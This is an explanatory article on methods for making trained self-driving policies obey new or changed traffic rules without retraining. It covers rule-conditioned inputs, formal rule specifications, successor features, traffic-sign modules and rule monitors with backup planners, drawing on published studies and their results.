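# How a trained driving policy can follow new or changed traffic rules without retraining

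## What a rule change asks of a driving policy that is already trained

Engineers once wrote by hand most of the procedure that turns a self-driving car's observations into movement. Many current designs instead use a driving policy, a function learned from data that maps the car's observations to a manoeuvre, a path or a control command such as a steering angle. The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed when the policy is in use.

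A driving policy trained on city streets with a limit of 50 km/h keeps to 50. If the city cuts the limit to 30, most human drivers will read the new sign and slow down. The policy may have no line of code containing the number 50, so an engineer who wants the car to comply has nothing obvious to edit. Researchers have proposed several ways around this, and how well each works depends on the kind of change and on how the policy came to obey the old rule.

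### How a policy learns to drive

Researchers usually describe driving as a sequence of short steps. At each step, the car is in a state and takes an action. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists position, velocity and heading as typical parts of a vehicle's state, and acceleration and steering angle as typical parts of an action. The state normally includes nearby road users too, and an action can be coarser, such as "move to the left lane". Each action leads to a new state, and the chain of states and actions is called a trajectory. A reward function gives each step a number, which is higher for better driving.

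States, actions, the reward function and the probabilities with which one state follows another together make up a Markov decision process. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the car got there. A policy assigns an action to every state. Its quality is its return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting a little less:

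r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1.

Imitation learning does not use the reward. It trains on recorded pairs of a state and the action that an expert driver took in it, adjusting the weights until the policy's actions match the expert's. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) points out that this gives good accuracy against recordings (an open-loop test), while the real aim is a high return when the car's own actions change what happens next (a closed-loop test). A policy can do well on the first test and poorly on the second. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, gives three reasons: each recording contains only one of several acceptable ways to drive, recoveries from mistakes are rare in the data, and errors can build up once the car reaches situations that no recording covers.

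Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The policy acts, the simulator computes the next state and the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with a high return become more likely. The Xiaomi team ran up to 196,608 simulated scenes in parallel to train a policy of 5.7 million weights from a random start. Its reward subtracts 1 for a collision and adds 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal. At each step it also adds a small amount, the product of six scores between 0 and 1 for factors such as comfort, lane position and speeding, so one very low score makes the whole product low. The system also includes a second network, which sees only camera images and learns by imitating the trajectories of the first.

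### Where the law ends up

In both methods, the law affects the network indirectly. In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) defined each rule in a simulated road network as a yes-or-no test with a weighted penalty. A car breaks the intersection rule if it is in or close to an intersection at a speed above 10, in the simulator's units. Its reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum speed of 50, minus 1 for each rule it is breaking. Close to an intersection, a car at full speed receives 1 − 1 = 0, while a car at speed 10 receives 0.2. Slowing down there increases the reward, so training adjusts the network's weights to favor it. Policies trained with three such rules drove more slowly and had fewer collisions than policies trained without them.

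The threshold of 10 appears only in the reward function. The network does not receive it as input, and the car no longer uses the reward after training, though it still drives cautiously. If someone lowers the threshold to 6 the next day, the trained policy does not change. A new training run would produce a different policy, because speed 10 would now earn −0.8 and speed 6 would earn 0.12.

Demonstrations are even less direct. Recordings from the example street show cars travelling at about 50. A network can reproduce that speed by responding to the sign, the width of the road or the pace of the car in front. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic case of this confusion, in which an imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the brake indicator is already lit, because the two coincide in the recordings.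 A policy that has learned a similar shortcut could keep to 50 under the current limit but might not slow down for a new sign.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the knowledge of traffic law in trained driving networks as implicit, and conclude that refining the weights for each new rule can be intractable. Retraining for each version of the law is expensive and may keep the cars off the road while it runs. It is hardly worth doing for a restriction that lasts a few days.

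Recent work on driving networks supports a slightly weaker claim than that no weight stands for a rule. Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers separate the responses with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a single-camera planner and then edits the planner's input images. In one scene, turning the green lights red strongly shifted a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

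The link between those features and braking was much weaker. The team amplified the most responsive features directly and compared the effect on braking with the features' response to edited lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The two matched in direction in 61 per cent of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. All of these tests were open-loop. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) report a more practical success. They improved driving scores, including traffic-light compliance, without retraining by suppressing features tied to faulty behaviour.

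So a network can hold recoverable traces of the things that rules are about, such as a red light ahead. But a rule also links the red light to stopping, and the evidence for that link is the weakest. Gagvani and colleagues also found groups of features that track the car's speed, but these are different from a representation of the speed limit. Suppression can remove something the network has learned, but it cannot add a new duty that the network has not learned.

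Adding a rule through the reward also affects the rest of the driving. The reward used for the main results of *DriveZero* has a term for speeding but none for red lights. In a separate experiment, the team added a red-light term, and the rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. All six of the policy's overall driving scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. Those scores give no credit for stopping at red lights, so they make the overall effect look worse than it is.

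### A rule as a formula

To state exactly what has changed in a rule, researchers often write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its basic units are atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "the light is red". The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine them, and operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" specify when they hold. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples in everyday language, such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left".

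Many traffic laws fit a single pattern, which Liu and colleagues describe as "when p, then q": p is the condition that triggers the rule and q is what the rule then requires. With G for "always", the pattern is

G(p ⇒ q)

and the red-light rule becomes

G((a light governs the car's lane and it is red) ⇒ not (the car crosses the stop line)).

A program can test a trajectory against this formula one step at a time. While the light is green, p is false and the implication holds whatever the car does. Once the light is red, p is true, so q must also be true. A single step with p true and q false makes the formula false for the whole trajectory, so the result is always 1 (compliant) or 0 (in breach).

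How a rule applies depends on how its atomic propositions are defined. If q forbade being beyond the stop line, rather than just crossing it, a car that entered the junction on green would break the rule as soon as the light changed. Other rules depend on what happened earlier. The Chinese overtaking rule that Liu and colleagues formalise requires the indicator to have been on for at least three seconds, which can't be checked from a single snapshot of the road.

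A rule's exceptions go into its condition. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) split each German rule for dual carriageways into a premise and a conclusion, then added the negated exceptions to the premise. Where the law lets drivers turn right at a red light after a full stop, the condition p in the red-light formula would also include "and the car is not turning right after a full stop".

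Vague wording in a traffic rule has to be turned into a number. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being passed. Courts have set the margin at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same margin for cars because they had no other figure.

### Four changes to one street

A rule parameter is a value inside a rule whose form stays fixed, such as the 50 in a speed limit. A rule is new in kind if it depends on a condition, or requires a behaviour, that no rule in training involved. The street can change in four ways.

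| Change | On the street | In the formulas | Parameter or new in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value | The limit falls from 50 to 30 km/h | "speed ≤ 50" becomes "speed ≤ 30" | Parameter |
| Another known regime | The street crosses into a city with a limit of 40 and right turns on red, both covered in training | Several formulas switch together | Nothing new in kind |
| Temporary ban | The right-hand lane is for buses only from 7 to 9 in the morning | A formula with the hour and the type of vehicle in p | Depends on what training covered |
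| New duty | Before a bridge, where one lane ends, drivers must let cars merge in turn | A formula with a new behaviour in q | New in kind, unless training included it |

A rule regime is a complete set of traffic rules, such as those of one city on one date. Switching between two regimes that were both in the training data requires no new behaviour, but the policy needs some way to tell which one applies. If the training data mixed two cities without labels, the policy can only infer the regime from how the streets look, and this fails when a city changes its law but not its streets.

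The temporary ban is the hardest to classify. Liu and colleagues simulated a case based on the lanes that Beijing reserved for participants in the 2022 Winter Olympics. Their car came up behind a slow vehicle on a three-lane road and moved left into the reserved lane to keep its speed. Staying out of a lane is ordinary driving, but the policy's training had included no lane closed to this type of vehicle. If the policy had trained with reserved lanes at varying hours, the hours of a new one would be parameters like any other.

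The German zipper merge, under which cars in the continuing lane let cars from the ending lane join one by one, is a real example of a new duty. Esterle and colleagues note that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind much of German traffic law, has no such rule, and that some US states have begun to adopt it. They also note that the rule contradicts the right-of-way rule because the German code does not list it as an exception. Adding a formula for a new duty can therefore require revising the old formulas too.

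Some changes are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues consider three versions of the gap a car must leave before it pulls back in after overtaking: a fixed 12 metres, 18 metres minus 1.5 seconds times the difference in speed, and the larger of the two. Raising the fixed gap from 12 to 15 metres would change a value, but switching from 12 metres to the second version makes the rule depend on the difference in speed, which it did not before. The text of the law stays the same even then, because it requires only a necessary safe distance.

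### What "without retraining" allows

A car follows a changed rule without retraining if the weights of its policy stay as they were. Its inputs may change, as may its map and any software around the policy. Even a brief round of further training, on the other hand, counts as retraining. Of the five answers that researchers have developed, four meet this condition:

- Engineers can make a description of the rules part of the policy's input and train it under many different settings, so that someone can enter a new value later.
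- A rule monitor can test each planned trajectory against the formula and hand control to a backup policy when the plan fails, as in the system that Liu and colleagues built.
- A planner can search for a trajectory at run time with the rules written in as constraints or costs, an approach that Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey at length.
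- A language model can read the relevant passage of the law and advise the planner, for instance to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, an example from the same survey.
- Developers can give up the condition and update the weights after all, as *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does with a reward that averages compliance over the rules active in a scene and penalises departures from expert driving.

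## Giving the policy the rules as inputs

A rule-conditioned policy receives a description of the traffic rules along with its observations of the road. To make the car keep to 30 km/h instead of 50, an engineer changes one number in the input, and the network computes a different action. This works only if the network has learned during training to treat that number as a speed limit.

### Why one policy might serve many regimes

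Most driving skills, such as keeping to a lane, leaving room for a cyclist and braking for a child, hardly vary between cities with different traffic laws. A company that trains a separate policy for each city has to teach these skills again each time, often from little local data.

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses American cities to illustrate the overlap in driving rules and customs, and its limits. A policy that learned to turn at junctions in San Francisco may do fairly well in Washington, more than 2,400 miles away. In New York it would turn right at red lights, which the city bans. In Pittsburgh it would set off at a green light and then have to brake for the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which an oncoming driver turns left across its path first.

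A single policy can learn the common part of driving from all the cities' data, provided that its input distinguishes the cities. Otherwise the data contradict each other. Two recordings may show almost the same red light, with one driver turning right and the other waiting, and a network that must output the same action for both will get at least one wrong.

A policy that takes the speed limit as an input can also adjust its whole manoeuvre to a lower limit, including its top speed, when it overtakes and how early it merges. Developers can test the policy at a limit of 30 before any city adopts one. Retraining, by contrast, produces a new set of weights, which could change the policy's behaviour in any situation.

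### The recipe

Let θ stand for the rule vector, a list of numbers that describes a rule regime. It might contain the speed limit, the minimum gap after overtaking, and a 1 or a 0 for whether right turns on red are legal. With reinforcement learning, the method has four steps:

1. Write the policy as a function of the state and the rule vector, a = π(s, θ).
2. Make the reward depend on the same vector, R(s, a, θ), so that the same action can earn different amounts under different rules.
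3. Draw a new θ at the start of every training episode (one run of the simulation) and keep it until the episode ends.
4. After training, fix the weights and set θ by hand to match the law where the car is driving.

Training then searches for the weights that give the highest return on average over all the regimes:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, θ)

The average, E, runs over the draws of θ as well as over what happens on the road.

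The intersection rule that Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues simulated shows why the policy needs to receive θ. Near an intersection, their reward is the car's speed divided by 50, minus 1 if the speed is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is sometimes 10 and sometimes 6. A policy with the threshold in its input can drive at 10 when the threshold is 10, earning 0.2 per step, and at 6 when it is 6, earning 0.12.

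A policy without that input has to choose one speed for both thresholds. Driving at 6 always earns 0.12. Driving at 10 earns 0.2 − p on average, where p is the share of episodes with the stricter threshold. If p is above 0.08, the policy does best by always driving at 6, which is needlessly slow whenever the threshold is 10. If p is below 0.08, it does best by always driving at 10, and it breaks the stricter rule whenever it applies.

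The reward must also depend on θ. Otherwise, the best action is the same for every θ, and the network can ignore that input. θ must also vary during training, or the network cannot learn what a different value requires and will respond correctly to one only by chance. Each entry added to θ increases the number of combinations that training has to cover.

With imitation learning, developers label each recording with the rules that applied where and when it was made. The variety in rules has to come from real drivers in places with different laws, whereas a simulator can set a new speed limit thousands of times an hour.

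Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 work by Kušić and colleagues for this general approach, but the citation fits poorly. Judging by its title, that work is about setting variable speed limits, like those shown on electronic signs over a motorway. A controller for that problem outputs the speed limit, whereas a car that has to obey the limit needs it as an input.

### A desired speed in the input

*Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this approach for simulated motorways. The policy has five actions: accelerate, decelerate, change lane left, change lane right, or continue as before. A network estimates the return from each action, and the car takes the one with the highest estimate.

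The network's input is a grid of the nearest vehicles and lanes, together with three facts about the car itself. Two are its speed and its lane. The third is the output of what the team calls a behaviour adaptation function, Ω(τ, θ), which measures how far the car is from the behaviour that θ asks for in the traffic scene τ. In the experiments it is a single subtraction:

Ω = desired speed − actual speed

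The reward has three levels of priority. If the car collides, only the collision penalty counts. If it breaks a traffic rule without colliding, only the rule penalties count. Otherwise, the reward depends on driving style, which includes how well the car matches the desired speed. The team drew a new desired speed for every episode, between 80 and 115 km/h on a three-lane highway and between 40 and 80 km/h on a stretch with a merging lane.

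After training, they fixed the desired speed at five values and measured the average speed of each policy, in metres per second:

| Desired speed | Highway policy, empty road | Highway policy, traffic | Merging policy, empty road | Merging policy, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| 17 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| 22 | 21.9 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 14.7 |
| 25 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 26.5 | 15.1 |
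| 30 | 29.2 | 25.7 | 30.4 | 15.3 |

On an empty road, both policies follow the input closely. Traffic holds them back at higher speeds, especially where cars merge.

The desired speeds in the first two rows, 12 and 17 m/s, are well below the highway policy's training range, which started at 80 km/h (about 22 m/s). The policy still came within 1.2 m/s of both. The form of the input probably helped. A car that is doing 17 and should be doing 12 receives Ω = −5, and so does a car that is doing 30 and should be doing 25, a case that training covered. The network also receives the actual speed, so the two inputs differ, but it can reuse much of what it has learned about slowing down when Ω is negative.

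Exceeding a desired speed matters less than exceeding a legal limit, though. If 12 had been a limit, the highway policy would have exceeded it by 10 per cent on average, and the merging policy went over the target on the empty road at every setting. An engineer could enter a lower number to leave a margin, or change the reward to penalize driving too fast more heavily than driving too slowly.

The speed is also the only thing that can change. The reward contains parameters for the German rules on keeping right, passing on the right and keeping a safe distance, but Ω includes none of them, so a new minimum distance would have no effect on the trained policy. The highway policy did not always follow even the fixed versions of these rules. It was too close to another car or overtaking on the right 1.52 per cent of the time, and it crashed in 2 of 100 test runs.

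Wolf and colleagues also trained a third policy on both roads. It learned to overtake on the right in the acceleration lane, where this is legal, but to avoid doing so on the highway. The rule depends on the lane type, and the network's input marks each lane as normal or as an acceleration lane.

### Gigaflow: one policy with many sets of penalties

The largest test of the idea comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. The same policy controls every road user in the simulation and learns from all of their experience. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world.

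If they all had the same inputs, they would all drive in the same way. The simulator therefore gives each agent its own size, its own limits on acceleration and its own reward. The reward is a sum of terms, and the weights on most of them are random draws:

- Reaching a goal or a waypoint earns 1.
- A collision costs between 0 and 3, plus an amount that grows with speed.
- Leaving the road costs between 0 and 3.
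- Crossing a stop line at a red light costs between 0 and 1.
- Smaller terms cover comfort, reversing, and the car's position and direction in its lane.

Each agent receives its own reward weights as part of its input, a method called reward conditioning. An agent with a high collision weight learns to drive cautiously, one with a low red-light weight may run red lights, and a few agents drive against the traffic. No agent receives the others' weights, so each has to learn to drive without knowing what its neighbours will do. Training among agents that behave so differently prepares the policy for bad drivers.

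Gigaflow operated at a far larger scale than any earlier experiment of this kind. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, and one full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in just under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates the cost at under $5 per million km at public cloud prices, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. The policy is small, with about 3 million weights, and a second network of the same size estimates returns during training. To save time, the training algorithm discards the roughly 80 per cent of steps from which the policy has little to learn, such as driving straight along an empty road.

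The team then tested the policy without further training (zero-shot) on three closed-loop benchmarks. On nuPlan, which starts from recordings of real traffic in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it averaged 94.7 against 88.3. On Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, it scored 99.16 against 94.3, using a formula the team devised to combine collisions, departures from the road and progress. In Gigaflow itself, with every agent set to drive carefully, the cars covered more than 3 million km on average between incidents.

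These are strong results for a policy that had never encountered a human driver. The CARLA result is slightly less impressive than it looks because the eight training maps were altered CARLA maps. All the tests were in simulation, and the policy received the positions of lanes and vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images.

The benchmarks are less useful as evidence about changing the law, because none of them changes a rule and measures whether the policy follows it. The nuPlan score even ignores red-light violations. The more relevant finding, reported only briefly, is that the trained policy became more likely to run red lights when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered its red-light weight.

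They also ran the policy on nuPlan scenes with 200 random combinations of the weights and looked for the settings that best explained the differences between trajectories. The most influential was the car's preferred position within its lane, followed by how close it had to come to its goal. The next four concerned lane position, comfort and direction. The red-light weight was not in the top six, so most of the variation they measured was in driving style.

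### Left-hand traffic

The policy handled nuPlan without any training on its maps. One of nuPlan's four cities is Singapore, where people drive on the left, and switching sides of the road is about as large a change in traffic rules as a car can face.

A likely explanation is that the policy practised driving on both sides of the road in training. The simulator randomly stretched, sheared, flipped and reflected the eight training maps, and reflecting a map of right-hand traffic produces a map of left-hand traffic. This is an inference, because the paper reports the reflections and the left-hand traffic separately and never connects them. It also gives one nuPlan score for all the cities, so the policy could have done worse in Singapore than in Boston.

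The policy's map input includes the direction of travel in each lane, so the policy can choose which side of the road to drive on without an entry in a rule vector. For laws that a map can express, such as one-way streets, this may be the easiest way to give the policy the rules.

### A penalty weight is a price

A penalty weight sets the size of the penalty for breaking a rule. It doesn't change the rule itself, and the policy may still break the rule when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

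In Gigaflow, each 0.3-second simulator step of delay multiplies the value of a goal by γ = 0.999. If a car is at a red light with a goal worth 1 just beyond it, a ten-second wait (33 steps) lowers the goal's value to about 0.97. Ignoring crash risk and the smaller reward terms, an agent with a red-light weight of 0.01 would do better to cross at once, for 0.99. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would get only 0.5 for crossing, so it would wait.

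But after 693 steps, or about three and a half minutes, the value of waiting also falls to 0.5, and a longer red light would make crossing the better choice. The team knew this and kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, so that agents with a high weight would never gain from running one. The trained policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks, but this behaviour carried over from training, and the reward alone would not guarantee it.

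The second limitation concerns changes to what a rule prohibits. For example, a city might start to allow right turns on red after a full stop. Gigaflow's only setting for red lights is the weight on crossing the stop line. Lowering it would reduce the penalty for turning right, but it would also reduce the penalty for driving straight through the junction by the same amount. To represent the new rule, θ needs an entry that sets whether a right turn on red counts as a violation, and the policy needs training with both values of that entry.

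Gigaflow handles speed limits in a third way, by having the simulator enforce them. Each agent receives a maximum speed as an input, drawn between about 48 and 108 km/h, and its car can't go faster however hard the agent accelerates. The policy has therefore learned to drive cars with different top speeds, not to obey a limit it could break. An engineer could build the same cap into a real car with a speed limiter, but a limit of 30 km/h would be well below any maximum used in training.

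### A code for the city

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to imitation learning. Their policy, AnyD, receives a camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the city. It plans five positions for the car over the next 2.5 seconds. The training data come from three public collections of recordings and cover Singapore and ten cities in the United States.

The network receives the city as a one-hot vector, a list of eleven numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects that city's own row of 512 values. The network combines this row with the image to compute a weight for each of the 512 types of visual feature it has extracted. A feature can therefore count for more in Pittsburgh than in Phoenix, while all the cities share the rest of the network.

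The main test was open-loop. It measured the average distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver, presumably in metres. The planner without any information about the city had an error of 1.16, and the complete AnyD system had an error of 1.05. Only part of the improvement comes from knowing the city:

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| No city in the input | 1.16 |
| City code simply joined to the other inputs | 1.14 |
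| City code used to reweight the visual features | 1.09 |
| The same, with two extra training objectives (AnyD) | 1.05 |

Joining the code to the other inputs, the most literal form of the recipe, gains only 0.02. How the network uses the code matters more. The two extra objectives account for another 0.04, and one of them concerns navigation commands rather than cities.

Singapore improved less than the average, from 1.10 to 1.03, even though it is the only city with left-hand traffic. A camera image of Singapore already shows which side people drive on, so the city code adds little. More training data also helped about as much as city information did. A planner without city information reached 1.02 after extra training on unlabelled YouTube videos, and AnyD reached 0.97 with the same kind of extra training.

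Zhu and colleagues tested AnyD in closed loop in CARLA, with left-hand traffic and driving habits that varied by town. Its driving score was 0.50, against 0.36 for a planner without city information. The gap overstates the value of the city information, because that planner also has a different architecture and scored worse than the team's own city-blind planner in the open-loop test. Zhu and colleagues call the closed-loop success rates quite low.

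A city code handles changes in the law poorly because it identifies a regime without describing its rules. If Boston bans right turns on red, Boston's code still selects the way Boston's drivers behaved before the ban. An engineer could enter the code of a city that already has such a ban, but the car would then also adopt everything else the network associates with that city. A twelfth city has no row in the table. The code is useful when a car travels between known regimes, which is the second of the four changes to the example street. The team left explicit descriptions of local rules to future work.

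### Changing the weights after learning

The methods so far all require training under many settings. Successor features avoid some of this training by separating the prediction of what will happen from how much each outcome matters. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, introduced them and tested them on a simple navigation task and a simulated robot arm.

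The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the distance covered and the number of red lights crossed. With φ for the list of features at one step and w for the list of weights, the reward is w·φ, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. In place of the return, the network learns to predict the discounted total of each feature if the car takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π:

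ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The expected return of the action is then

Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a)

The weights appear only in the last step, so someone can change them after training and recompute every value at once.

Suppose a car reaches a red light. If it crosses, the network predicts 10 units of progress and 1 violation. If it waits, the network predicts 9 units and no violation. With a weight of 1 on progress and −0.5 on violations, crossing is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9, so the car crosses. If an engineer changes the violation weight to −3, crossing is worth 7, so the car waits.

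A developer can also store several policies, each with its own predictions, and have the car take the action with the highest predicted value under the new weights across all of them. If the predictions are exact, the car does at least as well under those weights as it would by following any single stored policy.

The predictions still assume that the car returns to an old policy after its next action. If all the stored policies tailgate, no choice of weights will make the car keep its distance for long. The method also still treats rules as penalties, so the car can break a rule when the other rewards outweigh the penalty. Changing the weight on a feature that counts the seconds spent above 50 km/h cannot turn it into a measure of time spent above 30. A designer who expects such changes could include separate features for 30, 40 and 50 and penalize only the one that applies, but must do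 so before training.

### Signs and traffic lights as inputs

In all these designs, a person or a map supplies the rules. Traffic lights and roadside signs also convey many rules. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed this information into existing planners that turn camera images into a trajectory. They use a fixed list of four traffic-light states and nine categories of sign.

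A detector first finds the lights and signs in the front camera image, and a second network estimates their distance. During training, the planner must predict the position and type of each light and sign as well as plan a path. This pushes it to keep information that it might otherwise lose among the cars and buildings. On some benchmarks, the planner also receives a sentence about its own lane, for example that the lane continues straight ahead and that a green light and a no-right-turn sign control it. The language model BERT turns the sentence into numbers the planner can use.

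The team added this to six planners and reports better overall scores on all four benchmarks it used. On Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 56.4 for a planner called VAD and from 63.5 to 68.3 for a stronger planner, DriveTransformer. Both planners' efficiency scores fell, and the team interprets this drop as a correction of overly aggressive driving.

A further experiment tested whether the meaning of the signs matters or whether any extra task would have helped. On the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, one planner scored 25.1 without the module and 28.9 with it. It scored 26.2 when the training covered locating lights and signs but not telling their types apart, and 26.7 with traffic lights alone. Most of the gain therefore depends on knowing what the signs and lights mean.

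The planner trains on varied rules because red lights, green lights and turn bans differ from scene to scene in the recordings, and the recorded drivers respond to them. A new no-right-turn sign at a familiar junction is then another value of a known input, so the planner should be able to follow it without retraining, although the experiments did not test this kind of change.

The module is "plug-and-play" in that it fits different planners easily, but installing it takes a good deal of training. Zhang and colleagues trained the sign detector, and they trained each planner with the additional task. Only BERT and the network that estimates distance kept their original weights. Adding a tenth category of sign would require labelled examples and retraining both the detector and the planner. The detector also cannot pick up a change in the law that comes without a new sign, such as a general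 ban on right turns at red.

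## Checking the policy's plans and overriding those that break the rule

A policy that takes rules as inputs can follow a change only if its training covered changes of that kind. The alternative is to keep the new rule out of the policy and write it as a formula in a separate program, the rule monitor. The monitor checks the policy's planned trajectories, and a backup policy takes over when one breaks the rule. If the law changes, an engineer edits the formula without retraining the policy.

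Liu and colleagues chose this design after considering alternatives. They object to giving the policy rules as inputs because only laws of certain forms fit, and the input has no place for laws issued later. A conventional planner with explicit rules avoids these problems, but they think it usually drives worse than a trained policy in complex traffic. So they let the policy drive as long as its plans are lawful.

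In an earlier hybrid by Rong and Luan, a learned policy picks the general manoeuvre and a conventional planner finds the path that carries it out with the least violation of the law. Rules are easy to change in this design too. But if the manoeuvre itself is unlawful, such as a move into a closed lane, even the best path can break the law. An effective override must therefore be able to replace the manoeuvre as well as the path.

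### From a law to a decision

The first stage takes place before the car drives. Someone writes the law as a formula and chooses numbers for any vague terms, using expert judgement or statistics. For the law on reserved lanes, the result is

G(¬(the car is in a reserved lane ∧ the car is not of a permitted type))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For the return to the right-hand lane after overtaking, it is

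G(the car crosses back to the right ⇒ (its right indicator has been on for at least 3 s ∧ the gap is larger than the safe distance))

The monitor has to detect a violation before it happens. If the policy produced only a steering angle for the next instant, the monitor might not detect an unlawful lane change until the car was already on the line. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the policy long-term actions. Each action is a target position some way ahead, defined by a lane (left, current or right) and an acceleration from a fixed list. A network estimates the return from each target, and the policy selects the target with the highest estimate.

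A cubic curve then joins the car's position to the target. With p₀ and m₀ for the current position and velocity, and p₁ and m₁ for those at the target, the curve is

p(t) = (2t³ − 3t² + 1)p₀ + (t³ − 2t² + t)m₀ + (3t² − 2t³)p₁ + (t³ − t²)m₁

as t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the factor on p₀ is 1 and the other factors are 0, so the curve starts at the car. At t = 1 only the factor on p₁ remains. The two velocities determine the direction in which the curve leaves the car and arrives at the target. A prediction module adds the expected movements of other vehicles, and the monitor tests the whole predicted sequence against the formula.

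The backup policy uses the same kind of action. It samples several target positions, computes a curve to each, and discards any curves that are unsafe or don't satisfy the formula. It then ranks the remaining curves, mainly by smoothness, and picks the best one. The monitor and the backup policy use the same formula, so editing it updates both.

An override can come too late, since a car that is about to cross a stop line can no longer stop in front of it. The latest acceptable moment is the last one from which the backup policy can still produce a lawful trajectory, but finding it exactly is usually intractable. Liu and colleagues instead choose the targets so that every path ends with the car in a lane, at a legal speed and with no sideways movement. They argue that the backup policy can continue to obey most laws from such a state.

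At each step, the system then follows one of three courses:

1. If the policy's path is lawful, the car drives it.
2. If the policy's path is unlawful and the backup policy has a lawful one, the car drives the backup path.
3. If neither path is lawful, the car continues along the last path that passed the test.

The system stores a new path whenever the first or second case applies. The third case covers moments such as the middle of a lane change, when both planners may fail to find a new lawful path. The car then follows the stored path to a better place to switch to the backup policy. The car stays within the law only if the predictions are correct and the backup policy finds a lawful path before the stored one runs out.

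### A closed lane and a longer gap

Both test cases took place in the CARLA simulator. In the Winter Olympics case, without the monitor, the learned policy moved into the reserved lane to pass a slow vehicle. With the monitor on, the system rejected this path before the car left its lane. The backup policy generated eight paths, removed any that were unlawful or unsafe, and chose the one that best kept the recommended speed. The car passed the slow vehicle on the right instead.

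In the overtaking case, the car had already pulled out and accelerated, and had to decide when to return to its lane. The policy turned back when it was safe to do so but before the gap was as large as the law required. Liu and colleagues tried all three of their versions of the required gap, which give these thresholds at two speed differences:

| Version of the law | 2 m/s faster than the other car | 6 m/s faster |
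|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 m | 12 m |
| Variable (shrinks as the speed difference grows) | 15 m | 9 m |
| Mixed (the larger of the two) | 15 m | 12 m |

If the car is 10 metres ahead of the vehicle it has just passed and travelling 6 m/s faster, it may return at once under the variable version but must keep straight a little longer under the other two. At 12 m/s faster, the variable threshold falls to zero and the car could pull in directly in front of the other vehicle, which the mixed version forbids. In all three simulations, the monitor rejected the early return and the backup policy kept the car straight until the gap was large enough.

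These runs show that the mechanism works for a temporary ban and for three readings of one rule, with the same trained policy. The runs were illustrative, and Liu and colleagues published no violation rates, so it is unclear how often the mechanism works. The policy's input was eight numbers, the position and velocity of the car and of one other vehicle, and only one law changed at a time. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the prediction module would predict the scene's future correctly. They did not test the backup policy alone, so the benefit of keeping the learned policy remains an assumption.

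A monitor also can't detect a violation that lies beyond the end of the planned path. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that plans two seconds ahead and will break a rule in 2.1 seconds. By the time the plan includes the violation, the car may be unable to avoid it. In their most realistic case, a car is overtaking a long truck and must be back in the rightmost lane by the time it reaches a no-overtaking sign. Every short plan is lawful until the car is too close to the sign to finish overtaking or drop back in time.

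To address this, Huang and colleagues use a network that estimates future compliance from the present scene, including the distance to the next such sign up to 100 metres ahead. A conventional planner uses this estimate as a cost term. They report that the system can prevent violations beyond the planning horizon on recorded German highway traffic. However, the network learns from a reward based on three particular rules, so changing one of them would require more training.

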